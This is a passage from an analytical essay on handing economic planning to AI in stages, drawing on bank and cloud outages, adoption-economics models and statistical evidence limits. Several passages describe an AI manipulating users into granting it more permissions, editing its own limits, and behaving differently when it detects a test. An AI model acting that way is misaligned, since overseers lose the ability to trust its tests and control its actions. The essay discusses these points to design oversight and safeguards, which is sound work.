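A small trial might not have prevented this. TSB's own staff had used the new system before the move, but a trial with a few thousand users can't show how a system will behave with millions. The bank would have needed to move customers in increasingly large groups, perhaps 50,000 and then 500,000, pausing after each. That would have been slower and more expensive, because the bank would have had to run both systems together and make sure they exchanged payments correctly. The boundary between them could have caused new faults,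 as a similar boundary did in Murphy and colleagues' model.

No outside shock like Sri Lanka's explains TSB's failure. Criminals exploited the confusion afterwards, and TSB's chief executive told Parliament that about 1,300 customers had lost money to fraud. TSB had commercial reasons to hurry, since it was paying Lloyds for the old system, but it could have postponed the move again. Once customers had made payments on the new system, going back would have meant transferring those payments too. TSB repaired the new system instead.

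### What applies to an AI handover

These examples are not a fair sample of sudden changes, because people are more likely to write long reports about failures. Sweden successfully moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967. Switching some vehicles before others would have caused collisions. But the government had spent four years preparing, and most of Europe already drove on the right. A sudden switch can be reasonable when a halfway arrangement is impossible and the final one has been tried elsewhere, but no country has tried an AI-run economy.

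Sri Lanka's late reversal is a good reason for the ten regions to apply the endurance test before a national change, since a government can't recover a lost planting season by cancelling the order that disrupted it. They should also expect a national deadline to put pressure on testing, as TSB's deadline did. The United Arab Emirates may already have this problem, since it judges ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI.

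Murphy and colleagues' timber example also suggests how a regional trial of AI planning could mislead. Suppose one region's AI can pay any price for diesel while human planners in the other nine must keep to a fixed budget. The AI will outbid them, so its region's shops will be full while its neighbours' shops have gaps, and the AI will seem to be the better planner. The government might then extend it to all ten regions, where the advantage would disappear because there would be no human planners left to outbid. A fair trial would need the same buying rules for every region, or at least a record of the shortages the AI's buying caused elsewhere.

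The post-communist comparison is weaker in one important respect, because those countries were moving decisions from a central planner to millions of people, and handing an economy to one AI would do the opposite. When a Polish state shop closed, somebody could open a stall in the street outside. If the AI failed, there might be fewer people able to improvise. Russia's oligarchs are still relevant, since a supplier that profits from an early stage could use the money to oppose going back. But we can't use the slump of the 1990s to estimate how large the losses from an AI failure would be.

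An AI system can also be tested before it takes control. It can draw up delivery plans that nobody carries out while people continue to run the real system, whereas Russia could not run a second economy for a year to see what privatisation would do. A sudden, untested handover to AI is therefore harder to excuse than a sudden reform in 1992, when governments had little chance to test their plans first. Such tests still miss effects that appear only when people act on the plans. For example, suppliers would start to misreport their stocks once the AI's decisions affected their income. An AI system might also behave differently because it was being tested, which was not a risk with fertiliser in Sri Lanka.

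## When does theory favour going slowly?

Even if an AI does well on plans that nobody carries out, the ten regions still have to decide how many of them it should control first. Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop wild land in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). Because a forest can't be recovered once it is built on, waiting keeps open a choice that building removes. The usual test compares expected benefits, which are averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Arrow and Fisher showed that this test favours building too much if people will learn more about what the forest is worth, because it ignores the value of keeping that choice open.

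Their result depends on both irreversibility and learning, but not on any dislike of risk. If the forest could be replanted exactly as it was, or if we would know no more in ten years than today, keeping it would have no option value.

### A pilot in one region

Suppose an AI system for the ten regions has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. A sound system is worth 10 to each region that adopts it. A flawed one costs each region 50, because by the time anybody notices, the region can no longer go back to its planners. If all ten adopt it at once, the average result is

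0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

The government could instead start with one region and let the other nine follow if all goes well. The delay multiplies the value of the outcome in those nine, good or bad, by 0.95.

- If the pilot always reveals a flaw, a flawed system harms only one region. The average result is 0.9 × (10 + 0.95 × 90) − 0.1 × 50, or about 81.
- If the pilot never reveals a flaw, the other nine regions always follow. The average result is 0.9 × (10 + 0.95 × 90) − 0.1 × (50 + 0.95 × 450), or 38.2.

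The difference of about 43 is the option value of being able to stop after the first region. A pilot that never detects a flaw is only 1.8 worse than adopting everywhere at once, so a pilot needs to detect a flaw only a little more than 4 per cent of the time to be worthwhile.

A pilot can also justify trying a system that would otherwise be too risky. If the system has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, adopting it everywhere loses 20 on average, so a government that can only adopt it everywhere or reject it should reject it. A pilot that would always reveal the flaw if there were one raises the system's expected value to about 66.

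The answer changes if the regions can easily undo the handover. Suppose each region loses only 2 from a flaw, because planners take over again within days. Immediate adoption is then worth 88, while even a perfect pilot is worth only 85.75, because it prevents very little harm and delays the benefits in nine regions.

But the government has to be confident that it can go back. With these figures, immediate adoption beats a perfect pilot only if a flaw causes an average loss of less than 4.5 per region. If the chance that the loss will be 50 instead of 2 is more than about 1 in 20, the perfect pilot is better. A region that has never practised running its food deliveries without the AI has little basis for that confidence.

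These sums also set the loss from ten regional failures at exactly ten times the loss from one. That makes immediate adoption look better than it is, because a region that fails alone can get help from its neighbours. If the loss from a failure in all ten were 1,000 instead of 500, adopting everywhere at once would lose 10 on average.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy over many years. In its model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, every sector using it suffers damage and some of them can't switch back. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

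At first nobody knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm comes to light at a random time, after 20 years on average in the numerical example. Each year in which no harm comes to light therefore makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe. In the example, they initially put the chance that it is harmful at 20 per cent. Their estimate falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without harm and about 3 per cent after 40.

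A sector should switch once the extra output it would get this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In a simple version of the model, let O and N be this year's output from the old and new technologies, and let D be the damage as a multiple of N. The sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which harm would come to light, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the chance that the sector gets stuck this year. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait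 for it.

The last term explains the paper's most surprising result. At a discount rate of ρ, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g). If ρ is 4 per cent, the present value is about 71 for a loss growing at 2.6 per cent a year and 500 for one growing at 3.8 per cent. So if the new technology improves faster, it is much worse to be stuck with it after it turns out to be harmful. The benefits of a sound technology also grow faster, but most of them then come in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total.

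In their example, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. But with their figures, the faster technology first meets the condition above in the safest sectors after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. The slower technology overtakes it at around year 22. In both cases adoption begins gradually and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

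The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. A sector would then want to keep the technology even after learning that it was harmful, so faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. Some delay can still be worthwhile, and any chance that the damage will be large lengthens that delay. For the ten regions, the damage is small if a freight system sometimes sends lorries the long way round, but not if a dispatch system could black out the country.

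Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the harm, and that sectors may adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a single tax rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt. They therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others decide when to adopt it. The ten regions could do something similar by allowing AI freight planning now and keeping AI out of grid dispatch for several years.

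The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained the initial 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, to include lesser harms. They chose the 20-year average for harm to appear and assumed that half of the sectors could not switch back. People in the model learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology, so they lose no information by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use.

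### When people learn by using the system

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, disputes that assumption about learning. He argues that some harms appear only in real use, so a delay in which nobody adopts the technology brings no information about them.

The model in a 2024 draft of Gans's article has two periods. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share that adopted it, so adoption by a tenth of the economy gives a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and adoption by the whole economy makes discovery certain.

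Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 60. Without any learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below about 17 per cent. If adoption is reversible, the planner can try it everywhere, then abandon it if it proves harmful. With second-period benefits discounted by 5 per cent, trying it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 28 per cent. (The formula printed in the draft would give a higher figure, apparently because of a sign error, but the argument is the same.) Gans finds that even a fairly pessimistic planner may do best by adopting quickly, because the value of what is learned in the first period can outweigh that period's expected loss.

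In a model where a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts a new technology, the planner is more cautious when adoption is irreversible. A larger first step lets the planner learn more but leaves more of the economy stuck with the technology if it turns out badly, so the best first step is often partial adoption. Some adoption can be worthwhile even when the planner would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn.

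His assumption about learning can be applied to the ten-region example. If the chance of revealing a flaw equals the share of regions in the first stage, the average results are as follows.

| Regions in the first stage | Chance of revealing a flaw before the rest adopt | Result if a flaw costs 50 per region | Result if a flaw costs 2 per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 42.5 | 84.2 |
| 3 | 30% | 48.6 | 85.3 |
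| 5 | 50% | 50.9 | 86.3 |
| 7 | 70% | 49.4 | 87.1 |
| 10 | No later stage | 40 | 88 |

If a flaw in the system would do a lot of damage, a one-region pilot is only slightly better than adopting the system everywhere at once, and the best first stage covers half the country. Adopting it everywhere at once is best if the flaw would do little damage.

I would not take the five-region figure as advice, because it depends on the chance of detecting a flaw rising in exact proportion to the number of regions. Some flaws would show up almost as well in one region as in ten. If the software sent bread to the wrong towns, for example, shoppers in one region would soon complain. If a single region revealed half of all flaws, a one-region pilot would be worth about 60, more than any first stage in the table. Handing over five regions at once could also leave too few unaffected regions to help the others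 if the system failed.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about where evidence of faults comes from, and the source may differ from one fault to another. Gans doesn't want everyone to rush in. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, he accepts that the harms of AI may be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find problems while the damage is still limited.

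Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that could support either view. The regulator first decides whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a sandbox, a controlled trial with limited use. After a trial, it decides from the results whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers and regulators may disagree about the risk, and the regulator can't observe what developers really expect.

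### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A pilot followed by a single decision is a simple plan. A country would probably learn in both of the ways these economists describe. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where people learn by doing, as the scale of a technology increases, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale.

Trying AI in more regions and trying it for longer reveal different faults, so neither can fully replace the other. Adding regions won't reveal a slow loss of planners' skills any sooner, and even a long trial in one region won't show what happens when ten AI systems all try to buy the same diesel in a cold week. Some faults appear only after many regions have used AI for a long time.

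Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who oversees a company that is keener to expand than society is, perhaps because it escapes some of the harm it causes or takes an unusually large share of the gains. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. Once it has scaled up the technology, nobody can scale it back.

The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps the scale the supplier may reach in each period, based on the evidence so far. Across the ten regions, the cap might be two this year. It could rise to four next year if fallback drills go well, and stay at two if they don't. Below the cap, the supplier pays no special tax and can expand as slowly as it likes.

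Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any kind of tax, offers society a better guaranteed result. The guaranteed result is the average result under the worst combination of what the company might learn and what it might want, within the limits of the model. The proof has two parts. The first sets an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than having the regulator choose the pace directly.

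It is harder to show that the cap always does at least this well. A company that stays below the cap must have a reason, such as bad results in its own tests. Because the company is more willing to gamble than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down is also bad enough for society to benefit from the slowdown. A tax on each extra step could undermine this argument, because the company might stop to avoid the tax rather than because of bad news.

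The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its own rule. A government might announce strict limits and later want to replace them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it. It can therefore work even if the regulator can't bind itself in advance.

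The theorems don't show where the cap should be. To set it, the regulator needs an initial estimate of the chance of harm and the size of the gains and losses, as well as a good idea of how its own knowledge will develop. The theorems show that a cap gives the best guarantee, but not that it gives the best result on average. They also assume that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. A cap can't help if a company is too timid, for instance because it would pay for every accident while its customers received most of the benefits.

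Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should choose the limits and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they thought AI was perhaps still some distance from needing any such policy, but that is their judgment about the evidence and doesn't follow from either theorem.

The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why the cap on development has to be a firm limit. In its main model, only the company learns, and it learns only by developing the technology. The regulator gets the best guarantee from a fixed fee, no extra tax on further development, and a hard quota. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change as the regulator's beliefs change.

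The quota protects against misleading good news. Some technologies are harmless for years and then cause a disaster. Each quiet year makes the company just optimistic enough to carry on, although society would stop if it held the same belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this is the worst case under many other rules, including a tax charged at a constant rate, and that the losses can grow without limit as the technology does.

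The ten regions could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent at the start, and using the system in four regions would reveal an existing flaw 40 per cent of the time. If four regions use it without trouble, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 6 per cent. A supplier could truthfully report a perfect record in those regions while much of the original risk remained.

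### When a pause only adds risk

Slowing down is less attractive if the part of the system already running is dangerous. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this problem for companies developing advanced AI. It separates the danger of operating the current model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second, so if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime, it just adds months of exposure to the first.

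The same comparison works for a handover. Suppose three regions already use the AI, with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each month, and the rest of the handover would carry a further 10 per cent. If engineers can remove a twentieth of that future risk during a month's pause, the pause removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, so it is worthwhile. If they can remove only a two-hundredth, it removes 0.05 points and makes the country less safe. The government could also return the three regions to manual control during the pause, if they could still run that way.

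Gan's main result concerns governments that promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far development falls behind its normal schedule. In his scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without further safety research, so researchers must halve it almost six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17. The deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

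Even that is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the model. The plan he examines most closely puts everything into safety research for a year, then repeats the normal development schedule while using all the spare computing power for safety. It needs at least 69 per cent of the assumed productivity.

Gan bases his numbers, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He stresses that they aren't estimates, and notes that other forecasters give much lower figures. He also assumes that the company obeys the rules. But the basic point doesn't depend on his numbers. A minister who promises that the AI will run all ten regions by 2030, and that no region will adopt it until it is safe, can keep both promises only if engineers find and fix its faults fast enough, and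 nobody can know in advance whether they will.

Under Gan's basic assumptions, a pause does most good at the start, because early safety work protects everything that follows. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a year's pause moves to about the ninth month of an 18-month schedule. A regional pilot would have a similar problem if the supplier replaced the software before the other regions adopted it. The longer the government waited, the less the pilot's results might apply to the version it was buying.

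### What the sums leave out

In all these models, the answer depends on figures that nobody knows well. The table shows how much each assumption in the ten-region example would have to change, with the others held fixed, for adopting everywhere at once to be better than a one-region pilot.

| Assumption | Starting value | Pilot that always reveals a flaw | Pilot that reveals a flaw 10% of the time |
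|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is flawed | 10% | Below 1% | Below 6.5% |
| Later value lost by waiting | 5% | Above 56% | Above 11% |
| Chance that the pilot wrongly condemns a sound system | 0% | Above 53% | Above 3% |

A good pilot remains the better choice under almost any plausible figures, but small changes to those figures remove the advantage of a poor one. Spending more on making the pilot informative may therefore be more useful than arguing about the exact risk.

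The figure for the loss from delay matters most when there is a rival. A government that thinks another country will take its markets or gain a military advantage may put that loss well above 11 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Koh and Sanguanmoo's each describe a single economy with no rival state, while Gan represents the rival only by a fixed deadline. A real rival would respond to the first country's actions. A rival could also make waiting more valuable, since the slower country could learn from the faster one's accidents without suffering them. But if every country waited for another to go first, none would learn by doing.

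Regulators can also mistake a safe system for a harmful one, as well as the reverse. In the basic version of Gans's model, a warning of harm is always correct. Real pilots raise false alarms, perhaps because a bad winter or an incompetent local manager makes a sound system look dangerous. If the government then abandons the system for good, it loses the benefits in nine regions. As the table shows, a weak pilot is worthwhile only if false alarms are very rare, unless the government investigates a warning and tries again.

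The chance of a flaw is probably the hardest figure to obtain. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) collected experts' guesses of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which ranged from zero to almost 100 per cent. A failed food system is a different and much smaller event, but no country has handed its food supply to an AI often enough for anyone to calculate a failure rate.

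Growiec and Prettner also show that agreeing on the probabilities might not settle the matter. If there is a limit to how much AI can improve people's lives, their planner often prefers not to develop it unless the risk of extinction is zero. If there is no limit, the possible gains can outweigh that risk. The planner's choice therefore depends on a judgment about value that no pilot can test.

The regulator also needs someone to supply the figures, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms have little reason to report them truthfully if they want to develop it further than the regulator does. In the ten regions, the supplier would know most about the system and would gain most from a low estimate of the risk. The planners whom the system would replace would gain from a high one. A minister who has already announced a date for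 the handover has little reason to ask either of them to check the estimate.

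## How would a staged handover work?

In a staged deployment, the government hands over the economy in steps, each of which must pass a stated test before the next begins. The test and the decision that follows it are called a gate. The government can protect itself against a hurried minister by writing down the tests before the handover starts. If a fault appears later, the government can order a rollback to the previous version or arrangement.

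Each step relaxes a limit on at least one of three things that Stix and colleagues recommend controlling: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the job an AI does and the surroundings it works in. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as a connection to the computer that sends orders to depots. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with those means. Stix and colleagues focus on these three because deployers can restrict them today, while researchers still know too little about which abilities and tendencies could cause people to lose control of an AI.

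In a staged handover, the government would ask for each job whether a fault could spread to other systems, whether the AI needs each connection, and what harm the AI could do through it. A food AI, for instance, needs access to the warehouse database to read stock levels. If the usual login also allows price changes, technicians should create one that doesn't.

### From unseen plans to limited control

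Suppose the ten regions first hand the AI food distribution in one region and leave electricity dispatch to people, since a bad dispatch order can do harm within seconds. The table gives one possible plan, with invented thresholds.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | What triggers a rollback | What the AI may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unseen | A year of plans, including a winter, that would have left no district worse supplied | Regional food office | A plan that would have left a town short | Reach the ordering system |
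| Advises | Fewer empty shelves on days with advice, and planners catch 9 in 10 planted errors | Food office and an outside inspector | Planners start missing planted errors | Send orders |
| Acts with approval | Six months in which no dangerous order gets past the approvers | National safety regulator | One dangerous order gets past them | Send an unsigned order |
| Acts alone within limits, in one region | Two winters without a serious shortage, and a week's drill without the AI | Regulator and regional assembly | A town's stocks fall below two days, or planners fail a drill | Exceed its limits, sell lorries or close warehouses |
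| Expands to more regions | Each new region repeats the earlier stages, perhaps more quickly | National legislature, with each region's consent | The same fault appears in two regions | Approve its own updates or change its goals |

While the AI runs in the background, it needs only a copy of the data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US infrastructure security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends that operators push data out of the control network instead of giving the AI permanent access to it.

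Unseen plans make some mistakes easier to detect than others. Suppose the planners send 40 crates of bread to a village and shoppers buy 38. If the AI would have sent 20, its plan would have left the village 18 crates short. But if shoppers buy all 40 and the AI would have sent 60, nobody can tell whether the extra 20 would have sold or gone stale.

Once the AI gives advice, the food office should randomly choose which days planners see it. If planners could choose, they might consult it mainly on difficult days, and it would look worse than it is. The office should also plant some bad suggestions and, before the lorries leave, cancel any that the planners accept. A handful would be too few to measure how often planners catch errors. Even if they catch 45 of 50, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent.

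Approval becomes harder as the AI does more. Someone who spends one minute on each order can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so a freight AI that sends 50,000 orders a day would need more than 100 approvers. If managers let routine orders through unread, the AI is acting alone on them and should first have to pass the gate for acting alone.

The limits on an AI acting alone should also account for small cuts that add up. If the only rule is that it may not cut any town's deliveries by more than 20 per cent from one day to the next, five such cuts in a row could leave the town with about a third of its usual food. A minimum weekly delivery would prevent this. A separate, simple program should enforce both rules, because limits that the AI could edit would not constrain it.

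Any planner on duty should be able to stop the AI, but restarting it should require the regulator's agreement. The food supply must continue while the AI is off, so the system should switch to the planners' standing timetable. Going back to last month's version of the AI would be quicker and would fix a bad update, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that both versions share.

Stix and colleagues also warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances or permissions. Even without manipulation, planners who have had a year of good advice may trust the system more than the evidence justifies. The people who work with it every day should therefore give evidence at the gate but not decide alone.

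### How many regions should share one system?

Regions that share a food system may all fail together, so the number that can safely share one depends partly on how much help the regions outside it could send. Suppose again that each working region can supply 15 per cent more food than usual. This leaves out stocks, which would delay a shortage by only a few days.

| Preparation in the regions that use the AI | Most regions that could safely share it |
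|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Planners who can move 40% of normal deliveries at once | 2 |
| The same planners, and rationing to 60% of normal consumption | 4 |

With both preparations, a failed region needs outside help equal to 20 per cent of its normal consumption. If four of the ten regions fail, they need a total of 80 per cent of one region's normal consumption, and the other six can send 90 per cent. If five fail, they need 100 per cent, but the other five can send only 75 per cent.

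By this reasoning, AI could still run food distribution in all ten regions, but the country would need at least three different systems, preferably from different suppliers, covering perhaps four, four and two regions. The expansion gate would then test both whether the AI had performed well so far and whether the rest of the country could cope with a failure.

### What a clean record can show

Passing every gate does not show that serious failures are rare. Suppose each region has a chance r of a serious failure in a year. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n region-years (one region-year is one region using the system for one year) is about e^(−rn). This drops to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, which gives statisticians their rule of three:

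upper limit on the yearly failure rate ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of a record this clean would have been less than 5 per cent.

| Record with no serious failure | Region-years | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One region for two years | 2 | 1.5 failures a year |
| Four regions for five years | 20 | 15% a year |
| Ten regions for ten years | 100 | 3% a year |
| Ten regions for 30 years | 300 | 1% a year |

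A successful two-year pilot in one region therefore provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Showing that the rate is below one disaster per 100 region-years takes about 300 region-years without one, or 30 years even if all ten regions use the system from the start. A single disaster in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 region-years.

The pilot can still be worth running, because many flaws show up much sooner. But a government can't wait for proof of a very low failure rate before expanding the pilot, because most of that proof could come only from the expansion.

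Real records are weaker evidence than the formula implies, because ten regions that run the same software in the same year are not ten independent trials of a fault they share. The failure that matters most to the country is one that would stop all ten at once. For that failure, 30 years of national use count as only 30 observations, so the upper limit is 10 per cent a year.

Updates can also restart the count of region-years. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, all ten regions together collect only 2.5 region-years on each version. Versions usually have a lot in common, so the record from earlier ones is still useful, but nobody can say exactly how useful. The government could ask for fewer updates, but it would then have to live with known faults for longer.

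Some conditions may never arise during the trial. If an exceptionally hard winter comes once in 20 years on average, a five-year trial has a 77 per cent chance of missing one. Some faults also appear only when many systems run at once. Food, freight and electricity in one region are three jobs, which form three pairs that could interfere with each other. The same jobs across all ten regions make 30 jobs and 435 pairs. In most pairs, the two jobs will hardly affect each other, but a one-region pilot can't show which pairs are the exceptions.

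An AI may also behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI might do something similar without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of real use. The best model would rank a test as more test-like than a real case about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Testers therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same in real use, though the study doesn't show that it would behave worse. The food office can reduce the problem by giving the AI the same data and instructions whether or not anyone will carry out its plans.

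### Updates that went everywhere at once

Three recent outages show that a change can bypass a company's existing staged process. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released software in steps but almost instantly sent out the data or settings that controlled it.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these steps for the small files that specify what suspicious behaviour the software should look for, so that customers could respond quickly to new attacks.

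CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a version released in February 2024, which included a new type of file with 21 fields but supplied values for only 20. The tests and the early files let the last field match anything, so the program never checked the missing value. On 19 July a new file required the program to check it, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

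The update crashed millions of computers, and many needed repair by hand, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of installations of the affected type to be back online. Recovery took much longer than the rollback because a computer that keeps crashing can't easily download a correction.

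CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type without trouble. None of those releases tested the missing value, so more releases like them would not have revealed the problem. The company added checks for the mismatch and began releasing files to a small group first, then to larger ones, with a wait after each. It also let customers control when they receive the files. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now stay on a particular version, and that the program can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode.

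When the files protect people against new attacks, waiting leaves them exposed for longer, but the wait need not be long. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, faults this severe usually appear within minutes, so even a short delay can improve reliability considerably.

The fault behind Google's June 2025 outage, by contrast, lay dormant for two weeks. Google's incident report, reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a customer, describes a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within the customer's limits. On 29 May Google began adding a feature to this program, region by region. The fault didn't show up during the rollout, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June somebody made such a change and mistakenly left some fields blank. The data reached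 every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes of the start they had turned the faulty part off using a switch built in advance. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database. Google's service status page was down too, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice.

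Google froze changes to the program and promised to spread global data gradually, with time to detect problems. It also promised to let requests through if a check breaks, and to put new features behind flags, switches that let engineers turn a feature on for a few users at a time. Google claims that a flag would have exposed the fault before release. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) questions how Google can know this, given that the fault did not appear in live use for two weeks. The doubt seems reasonable, because a flag limits how many people a fault can hurt, but engineers find the fault in time only if something triggers it while the group is still small.

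The Cloudflare failure of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database access rights that engineers were making one part at a time. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine learning model to identify automated visitors. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the database produced a new file for this model every few minutes and sent it to the whole network. The parts of the database that engineers had already changed listed some entries twice, which pushed the file over a limit of 200 entries and crashed the software that read it.

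Since only some of the database had changed, good and bad files alternated at first. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so engineers suspected an attack. They needed about three hours to get most traffic moving. Staging the database change had made the fault harder to recognise, because nobody had released the file that depended on it in stages too.

On 5 December another settings change, made to help protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that it had put software through several gates but had let settings changes reach the network in seconds.

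Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished its repairs. It now releases most of its own settings gradually, watches the effects and reverses bad changes automatically. If the model's file is unreadable, the network keeps using the previous one. Engineers had also struggled to reach their tools during the outages, so the company created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. But repairs can introduce new faults. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage in February 2026 to a change meant to automate a customer request, and replacing risky manual steps was one of the repair programme's goals.

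For the ten regions, the equivalent of these files would include demand forecasts, delivery limits and the weight the AI gives to cost compared with shortages. A minister could change that weight in every region within seconds without updating the software. Each such change should therefore go to one region first, even if the others get it only a day later.

Staging needs an exception for emergencies. If inspectors find poisoned flour, every region should stop delivering it at once. The law could allow an immediate national order to withdraw a product but require staging for any order that redirects food. Even a withdrawal can do harm if the warning is false, so the order should expire after a day or two unless inspectors confirm the warning.

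### Evidence that doesn't take 300 region-years

Relying less on the AI can shorten the wait. Suppose a separate device checks every dispatch order and blocks any that would overload a power line. Engineers want such orders to cause serious harm less than once in 1,000 region-years. Confirming this by watching the AI alone would take about 3,000 region-years, or 300 years across all ten regions.

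With the device, engineers can test the AI and the device separately. Three region-years without a dangerous order would suggest that the AI sends fewer than one per region per year. Engineers could then give the device 3,000 different dangerous orders on a test bench, perhaps in a few days. If it blocks them all, it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. Together, the results suggest a rate of harm below about one in 1,000 region-years.

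The calculation assumes that the device's failures are unrelated to the AI's and that the test orders resemble the dangerous ones the AI would send. If the device and the AI rely on the same broken sensor, the device may approve orders it should block. The device also works only for harm that a simple rule can recognise, so it would not detect that a village's food had become a little worse each month for three years.

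Engineers can also create rare conditions on purpose. They could replay the worst winter on record, disconnect a depot's sensors, or feed the AI false stock figures and see whether it asks for help. Outside teams rewarded for causing a failure would probably try things the designers hadn't considered. These tests cover many more rare conditions than a pilot would, but only those that somebody has thought of or lived through.

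Near misses, in which a planner or a safety limit stops a bad order, are another source of evidence. A region may go ten years without a famine but have dozens of near misses. An increase from two a month to eight would be a good reason for a rollback before anybody went hungry. The regulator would need to receive the records directly, because a supplier that loses money by reporting near misses will tend to find fewer of them.

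### What current rules require

The guidance from CISA and its partners recommends much of the early part of this plan for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Under the guidance, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. They should test the AI on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that aren't in service, and only then in production. They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and decide in advance how bad its results must be before they go back to a non-AI system.

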